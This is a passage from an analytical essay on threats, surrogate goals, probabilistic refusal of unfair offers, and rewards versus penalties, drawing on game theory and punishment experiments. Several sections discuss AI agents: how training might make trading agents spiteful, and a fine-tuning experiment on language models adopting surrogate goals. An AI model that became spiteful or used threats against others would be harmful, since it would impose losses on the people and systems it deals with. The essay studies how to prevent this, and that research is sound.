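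The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-prompt method is less reliable than it appears in the table. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-prompt method produced answers for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. All the models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better with a simple prompt.

The experiment tested only whether the target gives in equally often. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner might answer rumours with an advertising campaign. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

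### Spite

Surrogate goals work on threateners who don't care whether their victims suffer, but they work less well on spiteful agents, who value other people's losses in themselves. Suppose Alice values each dollar Bob loses at one cent. Destroying his $10,000 is then worth $100 to her, which lowers the net cost of pressing the button from $500 to $400, while burning her own money would still cost her $500. She will choose the button unless Bob gives in to cheaper surrogate threats. If she values each dollar he loses at more than five cents, she gains by pressing the button even if she demands nothing, and no surrogate goal can protect him.

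For this reason, people who worry about threats between AI systems also want to keep those systems free of spite. Training could produce spite by accident. Suppose a developer trains two trading agents against each other and rewards whichever finishes richer. Taking a dollar from the rival then helps as much as earning one. An agent that wants its rival to lose will therefore behave just like one that only wants to win, and training won't favor the second. The developer could reduce this risk by rewarding each agent only for its own earnings, and could also test whether an agent will pay $1 to take $5 from a stranger who will never find out. An agent that wanted only to earn money or to deter others would keep its dollar.

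Training agents to punish could have a similar effect. Baumann mentions caring intrinsically about punishing extortionists as a possible defence against threats. An agent that cared about this would be believable when it threatened to retaliate, since it would want to retaliate even if it gained nothing else. But it would be spiteful towards anyone it considered an extortionist, including anyone it had misjudged. It would also have a reason to ignore their surrogate goals and attack what they really cared about.

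The 2026 experiment offers only weak evidence about this. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues checked whether their methods changed how often models agreed with statements typical of various personalities, and found little or no change. But only 11 of the usable statements were about psychopathy and 9 about Machiavellianism, and agreeing with a statement is different from giving something up to hurt somebody.

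### Whether burning a decoy respects the principle

When Bob refuses to pay and Alice burns $500, she does it only because he is supposed to mind. If Bob really has adopted the surrogate goal, she fails the indifference test and violates the principle, although she damages nothing he cared about before adopting it. If he has given the goal only to an AI system that acts for him, she pessimises the system's utility function but not his. This matters morally only if the system's preferences matter, in which case the surrogate goal has moved the harm from Bob to the system instead of removing it.

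But if the target only behaves as if it minded the fire, as an agent following logical decision theory might, then nobody dislikes the fire and Alice is not pessimising anyone's preferences. She still fails the no-influence test, because she burns the money only to keep her threats believable. Baumann even considers surrogate goals that would make a carried-out threat good by the target's original standards, though he thinks this version would be especially fragile.

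Bob doesn't break the principle by adopting a surrogate goal, since he does nothing to Alice. But she still makes $100 per threat, so his surrogate goal doesn't reduce the number of inverters. Yudkowsky's reason for the commandment was to reduce that number.

Supporters of the principle might want surrogate goals anyway, because they can adopt such goals and still never give in to threats. If all 90 people whom Alice threatened by mistake had had surrogate goals that she believed in and found slightly cheaper to threaten, they would have kept their money and she would have burnt her own.

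## Whether refusing unfair deals is enough

Surrogate goals protect Bob but don't reduce Alice's gains. Yudkowsky's main proposal for removing such gains is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that making them brings no gain, and to accept the rest. If this works, agents can discourage exploitation without looking for ways to hurt anyone.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose the responder in the $10 ultimatum game considers $5 each fair. She always accepts if the proposer demands $5. If he demands $6 and she accepts with probability *p*, he gets 6*p* dollars on average. This is less than the $5 he could have had for certain if *p* is below 5/6, so she accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. If he demands $9, she accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. In general, if his fair share is *F* and he demands a larger amount *d*, she accepts with a probability slightly below *F*/*d*.

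The table compares this rule with two alternatives. One is to refuse every unfair offer. The other, suggested by a reader of Yudkowsky's proposal, is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so the responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10 with 40% probability. Each cell gives the proposer's average payoff, the responder's average payoff and the average loss from refusals, in dollars.

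| Responder's policy | He demands $5 | He demands $6 | He demands $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything unfair | 5.00, 5.00, 0 | 0, 0, 10.00 | 0, 0, 10.00 |
| Accept in proportion to the share offered | 2.50, 2.50, 5.00 | 2.40, 1.60, 6.00 | 0.90, 0.10, 9.00 |
| Accept just under *F*/*d* of the time | 5.00, 5.00, 0 | Just under 5.00, 3.33, 1.67 | Just under 5.00, 0.56, 4.44 |

All three policies make $5 the proposer's best demand, but they waste different amounts. Accepting in proportion wastes half the money on average, even when he offers a fair split. She could fix that by doubling the probabilities, so that she accepted an offer of $5 every time, $4 with 80% probability and $1 with 20% probability. Her chance of accepting would then be close to that under Yudkowsky's rule when he demands slightly more than $5, but much lower when he demands far more.

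Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer averages almost $5 whatever he demands, so nearly all the waste comes out of the responder's share. She accepts slightly less than *F*/*d* of the time, and that small margin is his only reason to be fair. In Yudkowsky's fiction, children dividing 12 jellychips learn to widen this margin as the demand grows. They accept a 7:5 split slightly less than 6/7 of the time, and an 8:4 split less than 6/8 of the time by a slightly larger margin.

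The rule also works against proposers who commit themselves first. If the proposer has bound himself to demand $6, the responder still accepts just under 5/6 of the time, so on average he gets less than if he had not committed. A proposer can apply the same rule to a responder who will accept nothing below $6. He offers her $6 just under 5/6 of the time and otherwise offers less, which she refuses.

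This only influences a proposer if he believes that she will really refuse. Once he has demanded $6, she gets $4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so she is tempted to accept. He also can't learn much from a few games. A responder who follows the rule will accept ten demands for $6 in a row about 16% of the time, and during such a run she looks the same as someone who always gives in. The children in the story solve this by rolling a die that everyone can see. One reader wondered how anybody could do this in real life without getting into trouble for gambling with people's lives, and another suggested publishing a record of past decisions instead.

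### When refusing means a crash

Mikhail Samin, who has defended the rule as a general answer to threats and commitments, applies it to a game of Chicken. If only one driver swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and get −100 each. Samin thinks the fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2.

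Suppose one driver has committed himself to going straight. If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, he averages 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*). This is less than the 2 he would average by tossing the coin if *q* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. She therefore swerves 97% of the time, which leaves him with an average of 1.85.

Samin points out that this is far better for her than never giving in, which would mean crashing into every such driver. But it is worse than always giving in, unless it changes what other drivers do. If she swerved every time, she would lose 1 per meeting. Under the rule she loses 3.97 on average, about three quarters of it from the 3% of meetings that end in a crash. After 23 such meetings, she is more likely than not to have crashed at least once. If every driver would commit to going straight when she always swerved, the rule leaves her better off only if it leads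 about half of them to toss a coin instead.

The two games follow the same formula. Let *F* be what the person making the demand would get from a fair deal, *D* what he gets if the other gives in, and *R* what he gets if the other refuses. The other should give in with a probability slightly below

(*F* − *R*) / (*D* − *R*).

In the ultimatum game *R* is 0, so the formula reduces to *F*/*D*. In Chicken *R* is −100, which gives 102/105. Because the formula is a ratio of differences between his payoffs, its result doesn't depend on the zero or unit of his utility function.

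We can also apply the rule to Alice, who demands $1,000 from Bob and will otherwise spend $500 on destroying his $10,000. She has no right to any of his money, so *F* is 0 and *R* is −500. Bob should give in slightly less than a third of the time, which makes her threats unprofitable. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, or seven times what she asked for. The rule is expensive against threats that cost the threatener little and the target a lot, which are the threats a sensible threatener would choose.

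### Whether a refusal is a punishment

A responder who turns down $4 only because the proposer will mind losing $6 fails the indifference test, so the acceptance rule itself seems to require pessimising.

In the story, refusals take away only what the proposer would gain by being unfair. An unfair demand might be an honest mistake, so the children don't try to destroy everything the other child hoped to get. A child whose offer fails knows that nobody is punishing him. Someone who wanted to minimise the proposer's utility would refuse every time and leave him with nothing. Under the rule, the proposer still averages almost the $5 he would have got by being fair. The responder refuses more often when the proposer demands more, but only because the proposer would otherwise gain more.

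This does limit how much harm she does, but the limit applies only to his average payoff. Whenever she refuses, he gets nothing. In the ultimatum game, we can defend that on the separate ground that he has no claim on her consent. We can't defend it that way in Chicken, because refusing means driving into him. She would swerve if he didn't mind crashing, so she again fails the indifference test. He averages about what a fair coin toss would have given him, but a crash leaves him far worse off than if they had never met.

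The answer also excuses more than refusals. The fine of slightly more than $250 per threat that would have stopped Alice also takes away her gain and almost nothing else. In a discussion of blackmail, one participant described a policy of estimating how much the blackmailer stands to gain and doing whatever would reduce that to roughly zero. Sometimes this meant telling the blackmailer's acquaintances, to damage the blackmailer's reputation. This policy uses the same calculation as the responder but does harm instead of withholding agreement.

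Supporters of the principle therefore have to choose what the answer permits. If it permits anything that only cancels the gain from unfairness, it permits proportionate fines, and much of the disagreement with defenders of punishment disappears. If it permits only withholding one's own cooperation, the responder in the ultimatum game may turn down $4, but the driver in Chicken must always swerve, and any opponent who knows this will throw out their steering wheel. The narrower reading is closer to the principle's wording. But Yudkowsky expects that some correct version of his reasoning about the ultimatum game will cover every case, and to cover Chicken it would have to let the driver sometimes crash.

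### Proposers who come back

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the game. Suppose the proposer can demand $9 and, if the responder refuses, demand $5 instead. If she accepts the first demand half the time, he averages 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $5 = $7, and she averages $3. He does better still by lowering his demand by a dollar at a time. If she applies the rule separately to demands for $9, $8, $7 and $6, and then accepts $5, he averages about $8.33.

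She goes wrong because her first refusal no longer leaves him with nothing. He can still get $5 afterwards, so in the formula *R* is 5 and *F* − *R* is 0, which means she should never accept the demand for $9. Resolving to consider only fair offers after one refusal doesn't help her, since he plans to make a fair offer next anyway.

Samin suggests that she turn down all the early offers, explain her policy, and make counteroffers that favour her until the proposer reaches his best offer. She then rolls the die once, and if the result is to refuse, she refuses for good.

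This works if she can recognise a final offer and both sides can stick to the refusal. But once she has refused, both of them would gain by talking again, which is the problem Farrell and Maskin raised about punishments that hurt both players. There can also be innocent reasons to reopen a negotiation. Suppose a man wants $9,000 for his car and you turn him down. He tries another buyer, who he thought would pay $8,500 but who offers only $6,000, and he comes back asking for $7,000. If you refuse to talk, you both lose a good sale. But if you are known to reopen negotiations whenever a seller has had bad news, sellers will start high and then invent bad news. The reader who raised this problem knew of no strategy that allows for honest second offers without rewarding dishonest ones.

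### Honest disagreement about fairness

The rule is meant to let agents with different ideas of fairness deal with each other, and it does so better than refusing every unfair offer. But it still wastes money when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks he deserves $6 because he did more of the work, while the responder thinks $5 is fair. She refuses about one time in six, and together they lose an average of $1.67 per game. If he thought he deserved $8, they would lose an average of $3.75.

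In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a version without dice, in which an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair as long as the other side gets less than its fair share. For example, she might agree that he takes $4.90, she takes $3.50 and they throw away the other $1.60. This avoids the gamble but wastes about as much.

The children in the story also play a two-player game in which one player sometimes has to work much harder than the other. They agree that extra work should earn extra jellychips, but they have no obvious way to measure effort. One child proposes that they each rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and divide the chips accordingly, which works only if they are honest. As they play more, their ideas of fairness converge and they refuse fewer offers. A child who is unsure may offer an extra chip to be safe, and a child who thinks an offer was too generous may give one back.

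It is less clear that agents who don't trust each other can converge in this way. Suppose the responder raises her estimate of the proposer's fair share by 10 cents each time she refuses him. After ten refusals she will consider $6 fair, and he will get it in every later game. A proposer who expects this has a reason to be stubborn, which the rule was supposed to remove. But if she never changes her mind, they go on losing $1.67 a game. One critic of Samin's argument thinks the losses in real negotiations, which involve many issues at once, could be almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in. Samin thinks adults dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise their idea of fairness when the aliens refuse, and certainly not towards an unequal split. That keeps the rule safe from exploitation, but the losses continue as long as the disagreement does. Formal theories of the fair split would help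 only if both sides used the same one.

### Hidden payoffs and unclear offers

To work out how often to give in, the responder needs to know what the other side gains if it succeeds and loses if it fails. If Bob knows only that the button costs Alice somewhere between $100 and $500, he has to assume $100 to be safe. He can then give in less than 100/1,100 of the time, or about 9%, instead of a third. If he knows nothing about her payoffs, Samin advises him never to give in. The less Bob knows, the more often he has to refuse, and the more he loses if she turns out to be serious.

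In a more ordinary example, your local shop charges $5 more for something than a shop across town, and the trip would cost you $6 in petrol and time. You might go anyway, to discourage the local shop from overcharging. This makes sense if the owner is taking advantage of your laziness and enough other customers also shop elsewhere. But it may cost him $5 more to stock the item nearby. You would then be refusing a fair price, and if he went out of business you would have to make the $6 trip every time.

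Sometimes the responder can't tell what the other side is demanding. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a claimant who takes part of a fixed sum and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much was taken. The claimant might be a country building on disputed islands, or a factory releasing pollution. The responder can accept the claim or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The claimant can take more than the whole sum, in which case accepting would leave the responder worse off than fighting.

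If she accepted whatever the signal showed, he would take more than the whole sum, and she would do better to fight. So some risk of conflict always remains, even though each side knows exactly what the other wants. In the best equilibrium, he takes the whole sum and she fights if the signal is above a cut-off. He can't avoid the conflict by telling her he has taken less, because she has no reason to believe him. Suppose the sum is $10 and the signal's errors are normally distributed. Wolitzky's condition for the cut-off then implies that she fights about 4.5% of the time if their standard deviation is $1, and about 30% of the time if it is $5.

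The responder gets nothing in this equilibrium because, unlike someone following Yudkowsky's rule, she can't commit to refusing claims that would leave her a little. Suppose she could, and chose a cut-off just strict enough to make $5 his best claim. If the errors had a standard deviation of $1, she would have to fight whenever he seemed to have taken more than about $6.26. He would take only $5, but the errors would still make her fight about 10% of the time. A responder following the rule will therefore refuse some fair offers if she can't see them clearly, which wouldn't happen if she could.

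Playing repeatedly helps if both sides can see the signal. The claimant can then settle for less than the whole sum, because both know which signals require the responder to fight. If the responder doesn't fight after one of these signals, there is some chance that they switch to permanent conflict, which deters her from being lenient. A supporter of the principle may not want to rely on this, since permanent conflict hurts both sides and is meant to influence what they do. If only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky finds that a large class of strategies can't stop the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can make conflict rare. In a version where the first refusal starts permanent conflict, the probability that the two sides are in conflict approaches 100% over time.

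### Negotiating without incentives

A commenter on Samin's argument would stop thinking about incentives altogether in respectful dealings between agents. The commenter thinks it is somewhat manipulative to arrange the world so that another agent's values lead it to do what you want, whether you do so by threatening it or by making cooperation easier. The commenter's alternative is "negotiation", in which agents help each other make informed choices and try less to get ahead of each other. They needn't actually talk, since it can be enough for each to think about the other in a way that resembles a respectful conversation. On this view, when we welcome an incentive, we do so because the person offering it considered what we would have agreed to in such a conversation.

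This goes further than the principle, which forbids only acts done because another agent dislikes them. It would rule out choosing an acceptance rate of 5/6 for its effect on the proposer, and it would make some rewards suspect. But it fits the story, in which the children gradually learn what the others consider fair, and people who already trust each other may not need anything else.

The commenter admits to having no formal account of negotiation, and it is unclear what a respectful negotiator should do when the other side won't negotiate. Suppose the proposer demands $6 and refuses to discuss it. If the responder always accepts, the proposer learns that he can ignore her. If she accepts only terms that she thinks a respectful conversation could have produced, she may refuse him every time, and both would get nothing. Her motive would be better than if she rolled a die to influence him,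 but under the die-rolling rule he would average almost $5 and she would average $3.33.

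## Whether rewards can replace penalties

Refusing a deal only works against someone who needs your agreement. A factory can dump waste in a river without its neighbours' agreement, so they can't deter it by refusing. A fine might work, but a government that sets the fine just high enough to deter the factory chooses the amount because of how much the owner will mind paying it. The government could instead pay the factory to stop. The principle allows this, since a reward works through what the other agent likes.

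### Paying firms not to pollute

A reward has to be paid every time it works, even where the threat of a penalty would have worked without anyone being penalised. Suppose 100 firms each gain $10,000 a year by polluting a river, and the government always knows who is polluting. If it announces a fine of $11,000, every firm does better to stop, and the government never has to collect the fine. If it offers rewards instead, it must pay each firm at least $10,000 a year, or at least $1 million a year in total.

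The fine still costs the firms $1 million a year, because they give up that much by not polluting. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) point out in *Carrots vs. Sticks* that penalties leave people who obey a rule worse off than before, apart from any benefit they get when others obey it too. Rewards don't, since anyone can ignore the offer and carry on as before. So choosing between a fine and a reward largely means choosing who pays for a clean river. Someone who thinks the firms never had a right to pollute will want the firms to pay.

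Suppose that inspectors still catch every polluter but also find 5% of clean firms guilty by mistake. A clean firm then expects to lose $550 a year in fines, while a polluter loses $11,000. The fine still deters pollution, but five innocent firms pay it each year. Under the reward scheme, five clean firms would miss out on their rewards because of the same mistakes, which would reduce the government's bill to $1,045,000.

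Unlike fines, rewards can also attract people who never wanted to pollute. Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to keep an idle workshop that could pollute the river, and its owner can expect $10,450 a year for leaving it idle. If 50 people open workshops like this, the government pays them another $522,500 a year and the river gets no cleaner. These owners are like Nozick's neighbour with his plans for an ugly building.

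| Situation | Fines paid by firms | Rewards paid by the government |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 firms stay clean and inspectors make no mistakes | $0 | $1,100,000 |
| Inspectors find 5% of clean firms guilty | $55,000 | $1,045,000 |
| The same, and 50 idle workshops could claim rewards | $55,000 | $1,567,500 |

Mistakes would have to be very common to close this gap. As inspectors convict more innocent firms, the fine and the reward both have to rise, because staying clean makes less difference to how a firm is treated. With the smallest fine that still deters, innocent firms pay a total of about $53,000 a year if inspectors convict 5% of them, $250,000 if they convict 20%, and $1 million if they convict half. The smallest rewards that still work cost $1 million in all three cases.

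However, these totals only count money that changes hands, and transferring money need not waste much of it. Prison wastes more, because nobody gains what the prisoner loses. Suppose that each dollar of rewards wastes 5 cents on administration, and that all the harm from a penalty is wasted. With the 5% error rate, rewards of $11,000 waste $52,250 a year, and penalties that are just as bad for the firms waste $55,000. Rewards then waste slightly less, although the government pays out over $1 million. If each dollar wasted 20 cents, rewards would waste $209,000, far more than the penalties. The government also has to fund the rewards, and if it does so by raising taxes and punishing people who don't pay them, it has only moved the threat from polluters to taxpayers.

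Rewards work better than penalties when only a few people can do what is wanted. A country that wanted more good music could fine everyone who didn't compose any, but it would be fining nearly the whole population. Copyright rewards the few who can, and lawmakers don't have to know in advance who they are. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that if a reward costs as much to apply as a penalty and nobody makes mistakes, rewards are cheaper to apply when fewer than half of the people comply. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) predicts that societies will use more rewards as work becomes more specialised. But nearly everyone can obey the laws against theft and murder, and most people do, so paying them all would be extremely expensive.

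### One threat for many people

A government also needs far fewer penalties than rewards. Suppose it can afford to prosecute only one firm a year. It publishes a numbered list of the 100 firms and announces that it will fine the first polluter on the list $11,000. The first firm stops polluting, because it would certainly be fined otherwise. The second firm is now next in line, so it stops too, and so on down the list. The threat of one fine stops all 100 firms from polluting, and the government can repeat it next year. A single reward of $11,000 would persuade only one firm, and the government would then have nothing left to offer the others.

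Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, give the extreme example of a dictator who controls six billion people with one bullet. Everyone obeys because nobody wants to be the one who is shot. A threat can also be used repeatedly against one person. A criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting may get $90 from its owner today and another $90 tomorrow. The owner has paid $180 to keep something worth $100, and would have done better to refuse the first demand.

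The multiplication effect depends on the targets being unable to act together. If all 100 firms agreed to pollute, they would gain $1 million and share a single fine of $11,000. The police can control a large crowd for a similar reason. They can arrest the first few people who start a riot, but once everybody has joined in, each rioter is fairly safe.

Sharing the penalty can therefore make it ineffective. Suppose the government splits the $11,000 equally among all 100 firms whenever any of them pollutes. Each firm then pays at most $110, and it can't avoid paying by staying clean if another firm pollutes. All of them will pollute unless the government raises the total fine to at least $1 million, which is as much as the combined rewards would have been.

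The multiplication effect makes all rules easier to enforce, including bad ones. Alice could threaten 180 people with one button, but to buy anything from them she would have had to pay each one. A tyrant who could offer only rewards, and had to pay for them himself, would need to make obedience worth people's while. With penalties, he can make them do things that harm them far more than they benefit him. In *Carrots versus sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009) conclude that penalties are inherently more dangerous in the hands of a ruler who isn't benevolent. This is a good argument for the principle because it applies even if punishment would be useful in the right hands.

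### Workers who can't pay a fine

Contract theory studies what happens when an employer can see results but not effort. Suppose a farmhand would need $20 to make up for the effort of working hard. The harvest is good 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't, and his alternative to the job is worth nothing. To persuade him to work hard, the farmer has to make him at least $50 better off after a good harvest than after a bad one, since working hard raises the chance of a good harvest by 40 percentage points and 0.4 × $50 = $20.

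If the farmer can fine the worker, she can pay him $30 after a good harvest and take $20 from him after a bad one. She pays him an average of 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $20 = $20, which just covers his effort. But if he has no money to pay a fine, or the law forbids fines, she has to pay the full $50 difference as a bonus for a good harvest. That costs her an average of 0.8 × $50 = $40, and he ends up $20 better off than without the job.

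Economists call this extra $20 a rent. Ghatak and Wahhaj, in *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, describe the standard contract as a bonus that trades off incentives against the employer's wish to keep the rent. If the bonus costs too much, the employer may not try to get the worker to work hard. For example, if a good harvest is worth $75 to the farmer, hard work adds $30 to the crop's value on average and costs the farmhand $20 in effort. But the farmer would have to pay $40 for it, so she won't offer the bonus. Ruling out penalties therefore makes some workers richer but prevents some worthwhile work.

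Pain is a penalty that an employer can impose on a worker who has no money. Chwe (1990) uses a model in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* to show that threatening pain can be rational, and that the people who suffer it are those with bad alternatives. Suppose the farmer can beat the farmhand after a bad harvest. If a beating is as bad for him as losing $20, she only needs to offer a $30 bonus, and his average pay falls from $40 to $24. He still takes the job because his alternative is worth nothing. He loses his whole rent of $20 and she saves $16 in wages, so $4 of value is destroyed, not counting the cost of giving the beatings.

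The worker always works hard under this contract, but his employer still beats him after one harvest in five, because the weather ruins some harvests whatever he does. In the pollution example, a penalty that worked never had to be imposed. But when an employer can't tell bad luck from laziness, even a penalty that works sometimes has to be imposed.

If the farmhand's alternative were worth $20, he would turn down any version of this job that included beatings. If it were worth −$20, perhaps because he would go hungry, his employer could make the beatings twice as bad and cut the bonus to $10. Chwe uses his model to explain why employers beat child labourers but not adults during the industrial revolution. Even slave owners didn't rely only on pain. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest suggest that Roman masters used punishments for simple physical work and rewards for complex work, such as running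 a business, because with complex work it was harder for the master to know what to expect of the slave and to judge whether he had done it.

In later work on labour coercion, the employer can use force to make a worker's alternatives worse. If the farmer spends $10 on guards who make leaving the farm as bad for the farmhand as losing $20, she can cut his average pay from $24 to $8 and be $6 better off overall. The beatings and the guards both fail the indifference test, because she would have no use for either if he didn't mind them. Offering low wages to a poor man passes the test, as long as she did nothing to keep him poor. The principle therefore rules out coercing workers but doesn't require employers to pay them well.

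### Whether a forfeited deposit is a punishment

A deposit could solve the problem of the idle workshops. Each firm would pay the government $11,000 at the start of the year and get it back at the end if it hadn't polluted. Nobody could make money by opening a workshop and leaving it idle, and polluters would lose as much as they would under the fine. But the deposit has the same effect on the firms as the fine, so a supporter of the principle needs a reason to treat the deposit and the fine differently.

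Employers can also fund this arrangement themselves, by paying a bonus to everyone they haven't caught slacking. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that this is a penalty with the compensation paid in advance. Unusually high wages work the same way, because an employee caught slacking loses a job better than the alternatives. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying police officers well so that they would have more to lose by taking bribes, and charging them a fee to join so that they weren't overpaid.

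A bonus for everyone not found slacking is expensive if the employer rarely checks. Suppose an employer checks 100 of its 1,000 workers and one in five is slacking. A fine would fall on 20 people, and a bonus for those found working would go to 80. A bonus for everyone not found slacking would go to 980, including most of the slackers.

Whether a forfeited deposit is a punishment depends partly on what happens to the money. Gauthier's farmer, who is about to retire to Florida, could use a deposit to get his neighbour's help with the harvest. Suppose he gives the neighbour $500, which the neighbour keeps if the farmer leaves without helping in return. The neighbour would want the $500 whether or not the farmer minded losing it, so keeping it passes the indifference test. The bandits who took grain also passed the test, but the farmer offers the money himself, because the arrangement makes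 him better off.

Now suppose they agree that a lawyer will burn the $500 instead. The lawyer gains nothing by burning it, and the arrangement works only because the farmer would hate to lose the money, so burning it is pessimising. A supporter of the principle might still permit it, because the farmer asked for it and is better off, by his own standards, if he can bind himself. *Amazon's Bargemen* (2014) tells of bargemen who hired a man to whip them whenever they slacked, since otherwise each would leave the work to the others and nobody would get paid. The story appears to be false, but people could have good reasons to make such an agreement.

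Consent alone can't settle the matter, because the farmhand also agreed to be beaten. After the farmer hired guards, the farmhand agreed to worse beatings for less money. An agreement to be punished means little if the punisher has made refusal terrible. It means more if the parties could have walked away no worse off than if they had never met, as the bargemen in the story presumably could.

Who keeps forfeited deposits also matters, because a government that keeps them gains by finding clean firms guilty. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports evidence from nine economic games and judgement experiments that punishment by outsiders undermines cooperation when the outsiders profit from it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe avoiding this by sharing the money from violators among those who complied. The government then gains nothing from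 a conviction, and no money changes hands if everybody complies. Firms would still have a reason to accuse one another falsely.

Deposits are also limited by how much money people have. A thief with $50 can't put down the $2,000 it would take to deter him from stealing a bicycle, and hardly anyone could put down enough to deter a murder that would bring a large inheritance. A stranger passing through town has no agreement with anybody, so he has no deposit to lose. Deposits can replace many of the penalties between people who choose to deal with each other, but far fewer of the penalties in criminal law.

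### Experiments on rewards and punishments

These models assume that people reward and punish only when they gain from it. In experiments, people often spend money to reward or punish someone they will never meet again. Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, had one participant propose how to split $2.40 with another, and nobody met the same person twice. In some versions, the responder could then pay to raise or lower the proposer's earnings, and many did. The chance to reward had little effect on proposers' generosity and the chance to punish had some effect, but giving responders both options made proposers much more generous.

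Most of the other experiments use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared fund. The fund grows and is divided equally, so the group does best if everybody contributes everything, but each member does best by contributing nothing. Across many such experiments, both rewards and punishments have tended to increase contributions. But a group can contribute more and still end up poorer, because punishing and being punished both cost money.

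Sefton, Shupp and Walker, in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, studied 36 groups of four students. Each student had six tokens a round. A token was worth 10 cents to its owner if kept, or 5 cents to every member of the group if put into a group fund. After ten rounds, nine groups played ten more as before. The other 27 groups also played ten more, but each student got six extra tokens to keep or spend on other members. Nine of these groups could punish, nine could reward, and nine could do both. Each punishment cost the punisher and the target 10 cents each, and each reward moved 10 cents from one student to another.

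Rewards worked at first, but students in groups that could only reward cut their spending on rewards from 41% of their extra tokens in the first of these rounds to 3% in the last. By then, they contributed less than groups that could neither reward nor punish. Groups that could only punish kept contributing more than half of their tokens. But they spent 31% of their extra tokens on punishment at first, which made them poorer, and their earnings as a share of the maximum remained below those of the other groups. Groups that could do both contributed and earned the most. Only nine groups played each version, and the difference in contributions between groups that could only punish and groups that could do neither was not statistically significant.

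The design made it hard for rewards to last. The students knew which round was the last, and they couldn't tell who had rewarded them, so they couldn't reward that person in return. In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) removed both obstacles. Their 192 participants played 50 rounds in groups of four, could recognise one another from round to round, and didn't know when the game would end. Sixteen groups played the ordinary game, ten could punish, eleven could reward and eleven could do both.

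Contributions declined in the ordinary game but stayed high in the other three versions. Groups that could reward earned significantly more than groups that could only punish, partly because the researchers designed the game so that rewards created extra money instead of only moving it. Earnings as a share of the maximum possible in each version didn't differ significantly between the three. Among the groups that could do both, those that tended to reward good contributors contributed more. Those that tended to punish poor contributors contributed no more and earned slightly less, though the difference in earnings was only marginally significant.

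Rand and colleagues think that much of life resembles their version of the game, because we often deal repeatedly with people we know and can help them without giving up much. In such relationships, people can respond to bad behaviour by withholding rewards instead of causing harm. Strangers who will never meet again have no future rewards to withhold from each other, and the researchers accept that punishment may work better among them.

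Punishment can also fall on the wrong people, as when low contributors punish high contributors, perhaps out of revenge. Rand and colleagues report that this "antisocial punishment" is rare among participants from the United States and Britain but common in countries such as Greece and Oman. They expect that the option to punish could easily make groups in those countries much poorer. Otto (2026) writes that cultural background explains most of the variation across countries in how people behave in cooperation experiments. A rule that lets people punish whoever they think deserves it could therefore work well in one country and badly in another.

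### When punishment makes groups richer

The largest of these experiments shows that punishment can have very different effects even among similar people. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran public goods games with 7,100 people. They varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, and whether members could talk. Each game came in two versions that differed only in whether members could punish one another. The researchers ran a broad first wave and then a second with 20 new pairs of games, each played several times.

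They measured welfare on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

| Measure | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Welfare, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Welfare, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Welfare in the second-wave game where punishment did most harm | 0.72 | 0.40 |
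| Welfare in the second-wave game where punishment did most good | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On average, punishment made people contribute more but left them poorer. The average loss in the second wave was just short of statistical significance, but the differences between games were larger than chance would explain. The option to punish cut welfare by 44% in the worst game and raised it by 29% in the best. The largest increase in the first wave was 43%, but this figure is less reliable because it comes from grouping similar games that were each played only once.

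The effectiveness of punishment depended most on whether group members could talk. Punishment worked better when they could, and playing more rounds made it more effective only in those groups. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects from its members and reduces arbitrary or vengeful punishment. Punishment also worked better when members could give rewards, which fits Sefton and colleagues' earlier finding that groups with both options did best. How much a punishment hurt relative to its cost made almost no difference to the predictions of Alsobay and colleagues, though they warn that this may be a fault in their statistical model.

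People are bad at guessing when punishment will help. The researchers asked 500 members of the public and 53 academics to predict how well groups in the second wave would do with punishment. The academics did no better than the public, and none of them did better than the researchers' best statistical model. People who introduce punishment because they expect it to help in a particular case are probably too confident.

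In the experiments, group members punished each other on the spot, with no trial or appeal, and some may have been angry rather than trying to deter anyone, so the results don't show that a court would do more harm than good. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026, and MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) quotes one of the researchers warning of a large gap between these games and real policies. But the results do count against the simple argument that punishment must be worth having because it makes people cooperate. They also make it harder to claim that groups never benefit from punishment.

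### Offers to AI systems

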